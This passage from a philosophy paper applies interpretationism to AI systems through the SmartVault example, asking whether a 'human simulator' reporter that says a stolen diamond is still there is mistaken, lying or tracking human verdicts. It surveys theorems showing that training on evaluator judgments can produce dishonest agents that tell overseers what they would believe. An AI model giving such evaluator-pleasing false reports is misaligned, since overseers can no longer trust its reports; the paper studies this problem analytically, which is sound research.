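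Byrne means this as an objection. If the interpreter has to know what you would have told the hunter, she is no longer much like an anthropologist or an ordinary observer, who can't learn such things by watching you. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, defends interpretationism against him, using dreams as her main case. Most sleepers lie still and forget their dreams, so even an interpreter at the bedside would have no evidence of what they dreamt. But if she woke the sleeper at the right moment, he could tell her what he was dreaming. Cameron concludes that a subject has a thought if his actual behavior provides enough evidence for it, or if his behavior would do so in at least one suitable situation that does not arise. The interpreter in that situation needs only ordinary evidence, namely what the sleeper says when he wakes, and nobody has to know what would happen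 in all the situations that never arise. Byrne confuses what makes it true that someone has a thought with what an interpreter must know to find out.

Interpretationism is therefore close to dispositionalism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to have certain dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) says that a dispositionalist must consider all of an AI agent's behavioural dispositions to determine whether it has beliefs. Interpretationists add that what the agent believes and desires depends on the interpretation that makes best sense of those dispositions. On either view, a record of past answers reflects only some of the relevant dispositions.

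### What a finished network would answer

It can be hard to say what a person would have done in other circumstances. A trained network is simpler in this respect because training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes from any input it could receive. Its answer about the expert robbery follows from the weights just as its answer to last Tuesday's question does, whether or not anyone carries out the calculation.

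Many different reporters can agree on every case seen in training and testing. Suppose a reporter's input were ten yes-or-no facts and it always answered "yes" or "no". There would be 1,024 possible inputs. If training and testing covered 1,000 of them, 24 would remain, and 2²⁴ different reporters, nearly 17 million, would agree on every case seen. Any two of them would disagree on at least one of the remaining inputs. Once training has produced one of these reporters, there is a fact about which one it is.

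The two SmartVault reporters already differ when training ends, because one has weights that would yield "no" for the expert robbery and the other has weights that would yield "yes". An interpretationist can take this difference into account because of the answers the weights would produce, without holding that content depends on internal mechanism as such. As Cameron describes this kind of view, what is inside a thinker matters only through its potential to affect behaviour.

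This reply shows that the reporters differ in a way that interpretationists count as relevant, but not that they differ in content. One interpretation might still be best for both, depending on which interpretation best fits each reporter's answers once they diverge.

### Inputs that never occur, context and chance

What a reporter means now may depend on an answer it would give if a thief fooled the camera, even if no thief ever does. A sceptic may doubt that an answer nobody will ever hear could matter in this way. But the sleeper whom nobody woke was still dreaming of something, and the walker who met no hunter still believed that there was a rabbit. If thoughts depended only on what actually happened next, whether the walker believed this would depend on whether a hunter happened to be on the path.

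Some possible inputs should be ignored. A reporter's input includes a long list of numbers from the predictor, and the predictor would never produce most lists of that length. The network's answers to them may be arbitrary, and two reporters that differed only there would hardly differ in belief. Cameron's account allows for this by counting only suitable situations, though she acknowledges a threat of circularity in saying which ones are suitable. For instance, it would be circular to define them as the situations in which a system reveals what it really thinks. We can avoid this circularity in the vault case because an expert robbery is physically possible, the predictor could forecast one, and we can describe it without mentioning the reporter's thoughts.

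A test can also change the thing it tests. Byrne imagines a believer with astonishing powers of perception who has overwhelming evidence that nobody is observing him. As soon as an interpreter observed him, he would notice and lose the belief she was trying to discover. A network with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, because running it on a new input doesn't change the weights. If a system keeps learning during use, we can ask what a copy would answer before it learned anything from the question.

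Another objection is that an AI's answer often depends on context. A language model, for example, may answer the same question differently after a different conversation. But the conversation is part of the model's input, so the weights determine its answer in each context. Friedl and colleagues build this kind of variation into their definition of an agent. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the actual weather, a capable system will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is. Its answers change because it has new information, as a well-informed person's would.

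A reporter is harder to interpret if its answers change with context in no sensible pattern. For example, it might answer like the direct translator when asked in English and like the human simulator when asked in French. Its weights would still determine every answer, but it may not have a single disposition to report where the diamond is. An interpretationist could say that no single interpretation fits such a reporter well, which would still distinguish it from a reporter that tracks the diamond in both languages.

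Language models usually choose each word at random from probabilities they compute, so the same question in the same context can receive "yes" once and "no" the next time. The weights then determine the probabilities of answers. After an expert robbery, a direct translator might have a 95 per cent chance of answering "no" and a human simulator a 5 per cent chance. These probabilities differ before either answers, just as a loaded die differs from a fair one before anyone throws it. Chance makes a single answer weaker evidence, but it need not disturb the overall pattern. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes beliefs and desires as patterns that absorb "variations that might as well be considered random". He was thinking of physical disturbances in human affairs, but the point also applies to random choices among words.

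### Ignorance and indeterminacy

The sceptic might say that if nobody can tell the reporters apart, the difference between them is idle. Davidson's followers sometimes move from a tie in the evidence to the absence of a fact. Jonathan Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* (2011), explains that for Davidson, if several theories of a person's beliefs explain his behaviour equally well, it is indeterminate which is correct, and there is nothing further to discover. But Ellis, whom Cameron quotes, also takes Davidson's talk of belief to capture a structure in a person's "behaviour and dispositions to behaviour". So a tie produces indeterminacy only if the theories would still tie on everything the person would do. If they tie only on what he has done so far, we may just not know which is right.

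The developers of the vault are in that position. They can copy the network and run it on any input they can construct, which an anthropologist can't do with a speaker. But to test it on an expert robbery, they would have to produce the state the predictor would be in if it forecast one, and then know where the diamond was, even if they couldn't understand the tampering. They would have the same problem with a complete printout of the weights. Chalmers describes a project of "computational interpretation", which derives a system's attitudes from its algorithm, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment. Someone with these facts could in principle calculate every answer the reporter would give. In practice nobody can go through all the inputs, and the weights carry no labels showing which inputs correspond to robberies.

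### What training leaves open

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about the limits of what training feedback can guarantee. They represent the environment by a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. One diagram describes how the environment works, and another, the agent's subjective model, describes how the agent believes it works. The two diagrams differ if, for instance, the football referee in their example wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes, and so honestly overrules a correct report.

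In these terms, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

Pr_A(Y = y | evidence) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | evidence),

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's subjective model. An agent as a whole is honest if all its answers are honest under every shift, meaning every change in how the variables of the environment behave.

In the code-checking example, Y is whether a piece of code is correct, E is the engineer's verdict, and the system earns a reward if its answer matches E. Suppose that, given what the system can observe, the code has a 70 per cent chance of containing a bug, but the engineer has a 90 per cent chance of passing it. The honest answer, "incorrect", earns the reward 10 per cent of the time, while "correct" earns it 90 per cent of the time. Friedl and colleagues call this kind of mistake learnable. They define a robustly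 capable agent as one that gives the answer with the highest expected reward under every shift. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. The sceptic's argument does not apply to this case, because a direct translator would have said "incorrect" during training and so would already have behaved differently from the evaluation simulator.

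Theorem 5.2 is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Consider two goals that a system might acquire:

- to give the most probable value of Y
- to give the same answer as E

If the engineer is right about every piece of code in the training set, the same answers serve both goals there, and the goals require different answers only on code with subtler bugs. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere therefore does as well in training as any agent could. A training method that selects only for performance in training won't rule this agent out, so, according to the theorem, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

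The theorem shows only that the method may produce the simulator, not that this is the likelier outcome. It also assumes that the method is indifferent between all agents that perform perfectly in training. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem therefore does not apply to a method that reliably favours one kind of network over another.

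Theorem 5.1 also needs assumptions from earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on what capable agents must have learned. The best way of answering must depend on how probable different states of the environment are, and the agent's answer must not affect the environment except through the reward. Even then, the result holds for almost all environments, but not all. Theorem 5.2 doesn't depend on these conditions.

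Neither theorem supports the sceptic's conclusion. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy, or way of answering, to every possible shift. Two agents that agree throughout training are therefore different if they would answer differently under some shift, even one that never occurs. In the situation of Theorem 5.2, an evaluation simulator with an accurate model gives only honest answers in training, because the engineer's verdict is always the most probable truth. It is still a dishonest agent during training because of what it would say about code with a subtle bug. The impossibility result concerns what developers can ensure by scoring answers in training, and it presupposes that the agents already differ in a way the scoring misses.

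### Two models of the same patients

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, have a related result about what an outside observer can predict. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI is *grounded*, meaning that it knows exactly how well each treatment works in the population on which it trained. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The observer has to predict which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

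There are five equally common types of patient. Types 1 and 4 already have the blood pressure that the drug produces, and the other three don't. Two causal models make the same predictions about what happens to each type without the drug, but different predictions about what happens with it.

| Patient type | Already at the drug's blood pressure? | Treatments that work without the drug | Treatments that work with the drug, first model | Treatments that work with the drug, second model |
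|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | 1 | 0 |

Without the drug, treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent, so an AI guided by either model would choose treatment 1. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two models, but they make different predictions about what happens with the drug. The first puts the success rate at 20 per cent for treatment 0 and 80 per cent for treatment 1, while the second puts it at 80 per cent for treatment 0 and 40 per cent for treatment 1. An AI guided by the first model would keep choosing treatment 1, while one guided by the second would switch to treatment 0.

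Theorem 1 states when an observer can rule out a choice in advance. In the table, the drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, so the observer knows how each treatment works for them. For the other 60 per cent of patients, the AI's model could contain anything. To see whether treatment 0 can be ruled out, the observer assumes the worst for treatment 1 among those patients: it never works for them and treatment 0 always does. Treatment 1 then works for 40 per cent of all patients (types 1 and 4), and treatment 0 for 20 per cent (type 4) plus the unknown 60 per cent. The difference is

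0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

If this number were positive, treatment 1 would be better on every model the AI could have, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Because it is negative, treatment 0 is better on some model that fits the data. The second model in the table is an example, and it reaches the bound exactly. The corresponding calculation for ruling out treatment 1 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

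In general, when the AI has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out a treatment d* if and only if there is some other treatment d for which

P_d(Y = 1, z) − [P_d*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0.

Here z is the blood pressure that the drug produces, and Y = 1 means that the patient gets better. P_d(Y = 1, z) is the proportion of patients in training who had that blood pressure and got better on treatment d, and 1 − P_d*(z) is the proportion who had a different blood pressure. This last term is smaller when the new situation is more familiar from training. For example, it would be 0.1 if 90 per cent of patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. If the proportion of all patients who had that blood pressure and got better was 80 per cent on treatment 1 and 20 per cent on treatment 0, the result would be 0.8 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5, and the observer could rule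 out treatment 0.

Observers usually know less than this. Bellot and colleagues find that the two bounds widen if the AI is only approximately right about the training population. In one version of the example, they go from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Theorem 3 shows that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, training behaviour rules out nothing.

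The vault resembles another of their variations, in which the AI has learned a goal that is only correlated with the intended one. Suppose it aims at its own notion of health, and at least 90 per cent of patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure are healthy by the AI's. The bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions relate, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value. A reporter that aims at the human verdict has a goal that matches the truth throughout training but diverges from it later, and the developers don't know how or when.

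An interpretationist would see these as limits on prediction from a sample. An AI guided by the first model would choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, and one guided by the second model would choose treatment 0. Their dispositions differ even if no patient ever takes the second drug. Interpreting both AIs as having the same causal beliefs would leave one of the choices unexplained.

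### What fixes the subjective model?

Both papers assume that the AI has a model of its own, and the interpretationist has to ask what makes that model the right one to attribute. Friedl and colleagues try to stay neutral between theories of belief. They say we can understand robustly capable agents as representing the world, explicitly or implicitly. Bellot and colleagues are closer to Dennett, whom they cite for the idea that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. They say their model represents an AI's decision-making "in a way that tracks its behaviour" and makes no claim about the AI's actual cognitive architecture.

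If a model had to fit only an AI's behaviour in training, both medical models would be equally correct for both AIs. But Bellot and colleagues write that we don't know which model the AI has internalised, which suggests that there is a fact about which one it has. An interpretationist can explain this by requiring the model to fit what the AI would do under every shift, including the second drug. The AI's subjective model is then whichever one best fits all of that behaviour, and an observer who has seen only its behaviour in training may fail to identify it.

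Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem gives some reason to expect a single best model. Under the two conditions that Theorem 5.1 inherits, the closer an agent comes to making the best choice under every shift, the closer its subjective model must be to the true causal structure of its environment. Real networks fall short of the best choice under some shifts. A network that makes mistakes under many shifts may fit several models about equally well, and an interpretationist should then accept that the network's beliefs are partly indeterminate.

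An interpreter who knows what an AI would choose under every shift may still be unable to determine some of its beliefs. Suppose half of all patients would recover if given treatment 0, and half if given treatment 1. The same patients might recover on either treatment, or each patient might recover on exactly one. An AI that cared only about the recovery rate would have no reason to choose differently depending on which of these it believed. The interpreter would have to ask it what would have happened to a patient on the other treatment, and its answer would be more behaviour to explain. A system that answers questions therefore gives an interpreter some evidence that a system that only chooses treatments does not.

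Fitting a model to behaviour can also be too easy. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions of rationality, we can find probabilities and a utility function such that the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) discuss this theorem in *General agents contain world models* and point out that we may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that picks its actions purely at random, which needn't have learned anything. They set out to recover the environment's true dynamics from the agent's policy, rather than the agent's subjective model. An interpretationist who wants the subjective model can appeal to Dennett's requirement that attributing beliefs should improve our predictions. The random agent fails this requirement because, once we know the odds of each action,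 attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

The most serious difficulty is that the theorems assume things that an interpretationist has to work out. Because Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, the agent's model already contains one for whether the code is correct or where the diamond is. Richens and Everitt's theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. Lewis's interpreter has to work out Karl's desires along with his beliefs, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. After an expert robbery, the human simulator's "yes" fits a system that knows the diamond is gone and aims to match the human verdict. It also fits a system that aims to tell the truth and believes what the camera shows. In the proof of Theorem 5.2, the simulator has a correct model of the world and differs from the honest agent only in its goal. An interpretationist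 can accept that description if it is a better fit than the alternative for what the system would do, but even all the answers the reporter would give may not be enough to decide between the two.

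## Which reading fits each reporter best?

After an expert robbery, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". This difference in their dispositions doesn't by itself amount to a difference in content. Both answers could be about the diamond, with one of them wrong, just as two forecasters who disagree about tomorrow's weather are both talking about the weather.

An interpreter has at least four ways to make sense of the simulator's "yes":

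- *It is mistaken.* It believes that the diamond is there and says so.
- *It is lying.* It believes that the diamond is gone and says otherwise.
- *It is right about something else.* Its answer is about what a human would say, and a human would say that the diamond is there.
- *It has no view.* It produces the answer without believing anything about where the diamond is.

The world reading fits the simulator if its answer is a mistake or a lie, because either way the answer is about the diamond. If the simulator is right about something else, the human-verdict reading fits.

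### Charity and humanity

If charity only meant making as many beliefs true as possible, the mistake reading would be the worst of the four. It gives the simulator a false belief in every expert robbery, while the lie and human-verdict readings give it only true beliefs. The no-view reading gives it no beliefs about the diamond, true or false.

But counting true beliefs can mislead an interpreter. When Kurt mistakes water from a sprinkler for rain and says "Es regnet", it makes more sense to attribute a mistake that anyone in his place might have made than to make him right by taking the sentence to be about falling water. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, proposed in 1973, allows for such mistakes, and Lewis's version of charity resembles it. In Dennett's wording, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, we should attribute to a speaker "the propositional attitudes one supposes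 one would have oneself in those circumstances". Propositional attitudes are beliefs, desires and the like.

Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, similarly concludes from the history of charity that we make most sense of people by interpreting them as believing well, which is not always the same as believing truly. Philosophers disagree about what believing well is. Robert Williams thinks the right interpretation makes an agent as rational as possible, while Timothy Williamson thinks it makes the agent as knowledgeable as possible. Siantonas prefers the interpretation that gives the agent the best dispositions to know. If one interpretation has a traveller believing the station's timetable boards and another has him believing what he overhears from the staff, the first is more likely to be correct, even though the boards are sometimes wrong.

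The principle of humanity favours attributing a mistaken belief to the simulator if the simulator is in the position of someone watching the footage, who would believe that the diamond was there. But the simulator also receives the predictor's state, which registers the tampering. A person given a clear video and a million unlabelled numbers would probably ignore the numbers, but a person who could read them as easily as the direct translator does would know that the diamond was gone. The principle doesn't settle which of these people we should imagine being. Attributing the mistake is harder to defend if we interpret the predictor and the reporter as one system, because that system has learned enough about the vault to forecast the effects of the tampering.

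That makes the lie a serious candidate, but a liar needs a motive. The human simulator could be lying out of a desire to agree with people whether or not they are right, which a system that learned by matching human labels could easily have acquired. This desire would explain why it answers "yes" after an expert robbery, and why it answers "no", as a person would, when the diamond is safe but a faulty camera convincingly shows an empty pedestal. A desire to hide thefts would explain only the first answer, because a system with that desire would have no reason to invent a theft.

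Someone with that motive is not a typical liar. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who describes the bullshitter as someone who intends neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. It also reproduces an abstract in which Hicks and colleagues argue that the falsehoods of large language models are bullshit in this sense. The description fits a system that has never formed a view about whether the diamond is gone. Because a bullshitter may know the truth, it also fits a system that knows the diamond is gone and doesn't let this affect its answer.

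If the simulator has no view, we need to explain why attributing beliefs to it predicts its answers so well. Perhaps the beliefs belong to an imagined observer whose part the simulator is playing. When an actor improvises the part of a jealous wife, we can predict what she will say by thinking about what a jealous wife would believe, and we don't conclude that the actor distrusts her own husband. But the actor also shows what she really thinks when she is offstage. If the simulator never steps out of its part, an interpretationist has less reason to distinguish the observer's beliefs from the simulator's own.

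### A constructed example

Suppose that each reporter answers the question "Is the diamond there?" in 1,000 cases. In 950 of them, the footage is clear and a person watching it would answer correctly. In the other 50, a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so well that a person would say the diamond was still there. The translator always gives the true answer, and the simulator always gives the person's answer.

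A reading *fits* an answer if it would lead us to expect that answer, assuming the reporter says what it believes. We expect the truth about the diamond on the world reading, and whatever a person would say on the human-verdict reading. We can also amend the world reading so that the reporter's answers are still about the diamond, but it makes a mistake whenever the footage would fool a person.

| Reading | Translator's answers that fit | Simulator's answers that fit | Simulator's answers that are true on this reading |
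|---|---|---|---|
| World reading | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Human-verdict reading | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patched world reading | 950 | 1,000 | 950 |

On the 950 clear cases, every reading fits every answer from both reporters. The other 50 cases favour the plain world reading for the translator. For the simulator, the same cases count against the plain world reading but don't distinguish the human-verdict reading from the patched one. Only the number of true answers separates those two, and it favours the human-verdict reading.

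Relying on that number would make us misinterpret people. A guard who watched the same footage and answered the same questions would also be wrong in the 50 cases, and she too would always say what a person would say. The human-verdict reading would make all 1,000 of her answers true, but she is talking about the diamond, not human verdicts, and an expert thief has fooled her. We therefore apply the patched world reading to the guard, even though it makes fewer of her answers true. If that reading is right for her, the simulator's answers alone can't show that it is wrong for the simulator.

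We could patch the human-verdict reading of the translator in the same way. Perhaps the translator is trying to say what a person would say, but overestimates how much people can see. This fits all 1,000 of its answers, and it isn't absurd, since people who know a secret often expect others to guess it. But suppose we also ask whether a person who saw only this footage would say that the diamond is there. If the predictor can forecast how people react, the translator will answer "yes" while still answering "no" to the question about the diamond, so it doesn't overestimate how much people can see. The simulator will answer "yes" to both questions, as the guard would. More questions can therefore undermine the patched reading of the translator but not that of the simulator, because the simulator answers every question like someone who trusts the footage and has beliefs about the diamond.

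The totals also depend on the mix of cases. If expert tampering occurred in 400 cases out of 1,000, the plain world reading would fit only 600 of the simulator's answers, even though the simulator's weights and dispositions would be the same. A reporter's content should not depend on how often thieves tamper. So an interpretationist should give more weight to the kinds of cases where a reading fails, and to whether those failures have an explanation, than to the percentage of answers it fits.

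### What the extra clause costs

If interpreters could add clauses without penalty, they could make any reading fit any reporter. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a way to measure this penalty. He considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. We can always transmit such a picture by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits and which Dennett calls the bit map. If the picture shows a row of black bars, we can send a shorter message that describes the bars as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then lists the dots that don't fit. A pattern is real, he says, if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Each exception makes the description longer, and with enough exceptions it is no shorter than the bit map.

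We can treat the simulator's 1,000 answers the same way. We assume the recipient of our message knows what happened in each case and how people judge footage, but not what the simulator answered. Listing the answers one by one takes 1,000 bits. On the plain world reading, we can write "the truth, except in these cases" and list 50 case numbers. Each number takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 500 bits, or about 280 in the most efficient code. The patched reading replaces the list with the phrase "except where the footage would fool a person". The phrase is the same length for a million cases as for 1,000, while the list grows with the number of exceptions, so the patched reading soon gives a shorter message as cases are added.

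The human-verdict reading needs no exceptions, because we can state it as "what a person would say". The patched reading picks out the same answers in every possible case, since a reporter that gives the true answer when a person would be right, and the person's wrong answer otherwise, always gives the person's answer. The patch therefore adds only a few words. The shorter phrase may not express the simpler or more natural idea, however, because spelling out what a person would say requires an account of how people form beliefs about diamonds.

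Dennett also lets us settle for a rough pattern that has exceptions. In one of his examples, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with a lot of noise. Brown found some order in that noise and uses a more complicated pattern with only 5 per cent noise. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of the patterns is real. Which one to use depends partly on how hard the calculations are and how dangerous the errors would be. The vault's owner could similarly treat the simulator as reporting on the diamond with 5 per cent noise, and correctly predict 95 per cent of its answers. But he would be wrong about every expert robbery, when he most needs to be right.

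Dennett illustrates how two interpretations could tie with Brown and Jones, who both interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Both may predict well in the long run, with no pattern in their successes that would let either improve. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact makes one interpretation a description of Ella's real beliefs. Details of what was happening inside her just before she acted would have favoured Brown, but he would have had to leave the intentional stance to use them, and Dennett doesn't think they refute Jones's interpretation.

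The plain world reading and the human-verdict reading of the simulator don't tie in this way, because the human-verdict reading does better whenever the footage would fool a person. Someone using the world reading could notice this pattern and add the patch. The two readings would then always give the same predictions of the simulator's answers and differ only over which of those answers are errors.

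A footnote in Dennett's paper describes such a case, in which two people agree exactly about what an artefact will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, or idealised computers. They therefore disagree about when it has made an error. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is. An interpretationist who agrees with him should say the same about the simulator, unless something besides its answers, such as its actions, favours one reading.

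Dennett doesn't accept every patch. An interpreter might insist that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, which she did because of some fantasy, and so on. When the excuses multiply like this, he thinks we can reject the interpretation as simply wrong. The simulator's patch avoids this problem because a single clause covers all its errors and the guard's.

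### Any behaviour fits some reading

There are many more than two available readings. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, not just how it has responded so far. The theorist looks for an imagined environment and a goal such that the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of achieving the goal at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, and it needn't resemble the real one. They show that every system has at least one such reading, and usually many. Some are trivial. For example, if the imagined environment guarantees success whatever the system does, any behaviour is as good as any other.

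A reading can single out a system's behaviour as the only best one exactly when that behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. To construct such a reading, we imagine an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it would in fact do. No reading can single out the behaviour of a system that chooses at random between several actions, because always choosing one of them would serve the goal just as well.

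At least two readings of this kind fit the human simulator. On the first, it knows what the predictor knows and aims to agree with people; on the second, it aims to tell the truth but trusts the footage. On either reading, every answer the simulator would give is the best one available. So even complete knowledge of its dispositions isn't enough to choose between the two, unless interpretation has to meet some further standard.

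Requiring a system's beliefs to change sensibly as it learns does not eliminate any readings, at least for systems with no limits on memory or computing power. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a reading of such a system works now, an updated version of it works at the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, except that the system must also reason as if it had not yet succeeded.

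Their example is an agent that can't tell which of two environments it is in. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded and is in X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it has failed so far and is in Y, where it needs to take action B. Since it only has to succeed once, it should do B. An observer who saw this choice could say that the agent believes it is in Y, or that it believes it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there. The two readings of the simulator similarly explain the same answer by combining different beliefs with different goals.

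The theorem shows only that each of these readings is consistent with the system's behaviour, not that they are all equally good. McGregor and colleagues say their framework can't yet rank readings as better or more natural, and they doubt it is ever useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that an account of limited memory and computing power would help. The framework also leaves out the system's real surroundings, which Dennett thinks help determine content.

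It also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits and the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49. This doesn't matter for the two readings of the simulator, because the diamond can be gone when a person would say it is there. The theorem gives interpretationists a good reason to want a standard such as humanity, since consistency with behaviour rules out so little, but no reason to think that every such standard must fail.

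### Do the words keep their English meaning?

Even if the simulator's beliefs are about human verdicts, its words might still be about the diamond. In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis tries to explain how a community's sentences get their meanings. He treats a language as a formal object that pairs sentences with meanings. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he holds that a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by a common interest in communication. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) defines being truthful in a language as trying never to utter a sentence that is not true in it. Being trusting means believing what other people's sentences mean in it.

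The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions for such a convention. Everyone is truthful and trusting in the language, and everyone believes that the others are. This belief gives each person a reason to be truthful and trusting too. People prefer that everyone conform, rather than nearly everyone. Some other language would have served as well. Everyone knows all of this, knows that the others know it, and so on.

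Verdict English is an imaginary language just like English except that "The diamond is there" is true if and only if a person who saw the footage would say so. The simulator never says anything false in Verdict English. But the people around the vault have no convention of trust in that language. When the owner hears "The diamond is there", he comes to believe that the diamond is there, not merely that somebody would say so. If he finds the pedestal empty, he will say that the answer was false. On Lewis's account, the sentence as these people use it is about the diamond. Whether the simulator uses the same language is harder to settle, because taking part in the convention requires beliefs about other speakers, which the simulator may not have.

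Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without suitable intentions a system's words mean nothing. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see it is the kind of bat used in sport. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that Sita has said something false, and conclude that her intention helps determine which kind of bat she is talking about. She needn't have put this intention into words, as long as a thought about the animal explains what she said.

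They think that language models lack even intentions of this modest kind. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, the fragments into which software divides text, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together. If English words had meant wildly different things but occurred in the same patterns, a model would have learned the same weights and produced the same text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we give its output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Mallory, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, similarly describes chatbot outputs as literally meaningless but meaningful within a kind of make-believe.

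These arguments are less persuasive for the SmartVault than for a model that learns only from text. The reporters learn from labels people give to particular events, and they can use a predictor that tracks those events. If people had used "diamond" to mean the pedestal, they would have given different labels after a robbery, and training would have produced reporters that gave different answers.

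In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject the premise that words need such intentions, even for human speakers. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". He has said something false about rats, and would lose the point in a quiz, although he never intended to mention rats. Stone and Stojnić think that what he said depends on which word his language processing selected and how that word came down to him from earlier speakers. This could also explain the bat example, since Sita selected the word for the animal. The slip is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain, because the thought that explains the speaker's words is about cats.

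According to Stone and Stojnić, language models also pick up words from earlier speakers and select among them, so their outputs have ordinary meanings. They compare the models to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules. They also point out that critics of chatbots rely on ordinary meaning. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading every word. We can call that reply false only if it means what it would in English.

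They hold that very different mechanisms can produce sentences with the same meaning. They imagine three chatbots that produce the same conversation. One has a humanlike intelligence, another mindlessly stitches together and paraphrases passages from a collection of texts, and the third works by the calculations that actual language models use. On their view, the sentences mean the same in all three cases. If that is right, "The diamond is there" means the same whether a direct translator or a human simulator produces it, and it is false after an expert robbery.

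Some reporters might not produce words. Suppose the simulator only switches on a lamp that the developers have labelled "Diamond present". The simulator selects no words, so Stone and Stojnić's account doesn't apply, but the lamp still has a meaning because the developers and the owner have agreed to use it as a sign that the diamond is there. A railway departure board similarly gets its meaning from its designers. The lamp would have the same meaning however the reporter decided when to switch it on, though the method would affect how reliable the sign is.

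We can't infer what a speaker has in mind from a sentence's public meaning. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", not knowing that his patient has swapped rooms with someone else. A nurse who treats the woman now in Room 9 has followed the doctor's words but not what he meant. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by its sentences. So the simulator could have beliefs only about human verdicts and still produce a false sentence about the diamond.

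If the public meaning of the words is fixed, the human-verdict reading can still make all 1,000 of the simulator's beliefs true, but not all 1,000 of its sentences. The interpreter then has to explain why a system with beliefs only about human verdicts keeps expressing them in sentences about a diamond. One possible explanation is that in every training case, "The diamond is there" was true if and only if a person would have said so, so training gave the simulator no reason to distinguish the two.

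## Does simplicity or naturalness favour the reading about the world?

The human-verdict reading and the patched world reading predict exactly the same answers from the human simulator, so an interpreter can't choose between them by fit. When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and an interpreter might do the same. Lewis thought that interpreters need a standard like this anyway, because fit alone leaves far too many interpretations of any person.

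### Putnam's argument

In the late 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that making our theories come out true can't be enough to fix what our words refer to, unless we accept a startling conclusion about truth. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, restates the argument, and a small version is easy to construct. Suppose a thief has the diamond in his pack, and a guard's whole theory of the vault consists of two sentences:

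- The diamond is on the pedestal.
- The camera is not on the pedestal.

We would call the first sentence false. But suppose an interpretation is correct as long as it makes the guard's theory true. Let "diamond", "pedestal" and "camera" refer to the usual things, and let "is on" apply to exactly one pair, the diamond and the pedestal, wherever they are. Both sentences are then true, even though the diamond is in the thief's pack.

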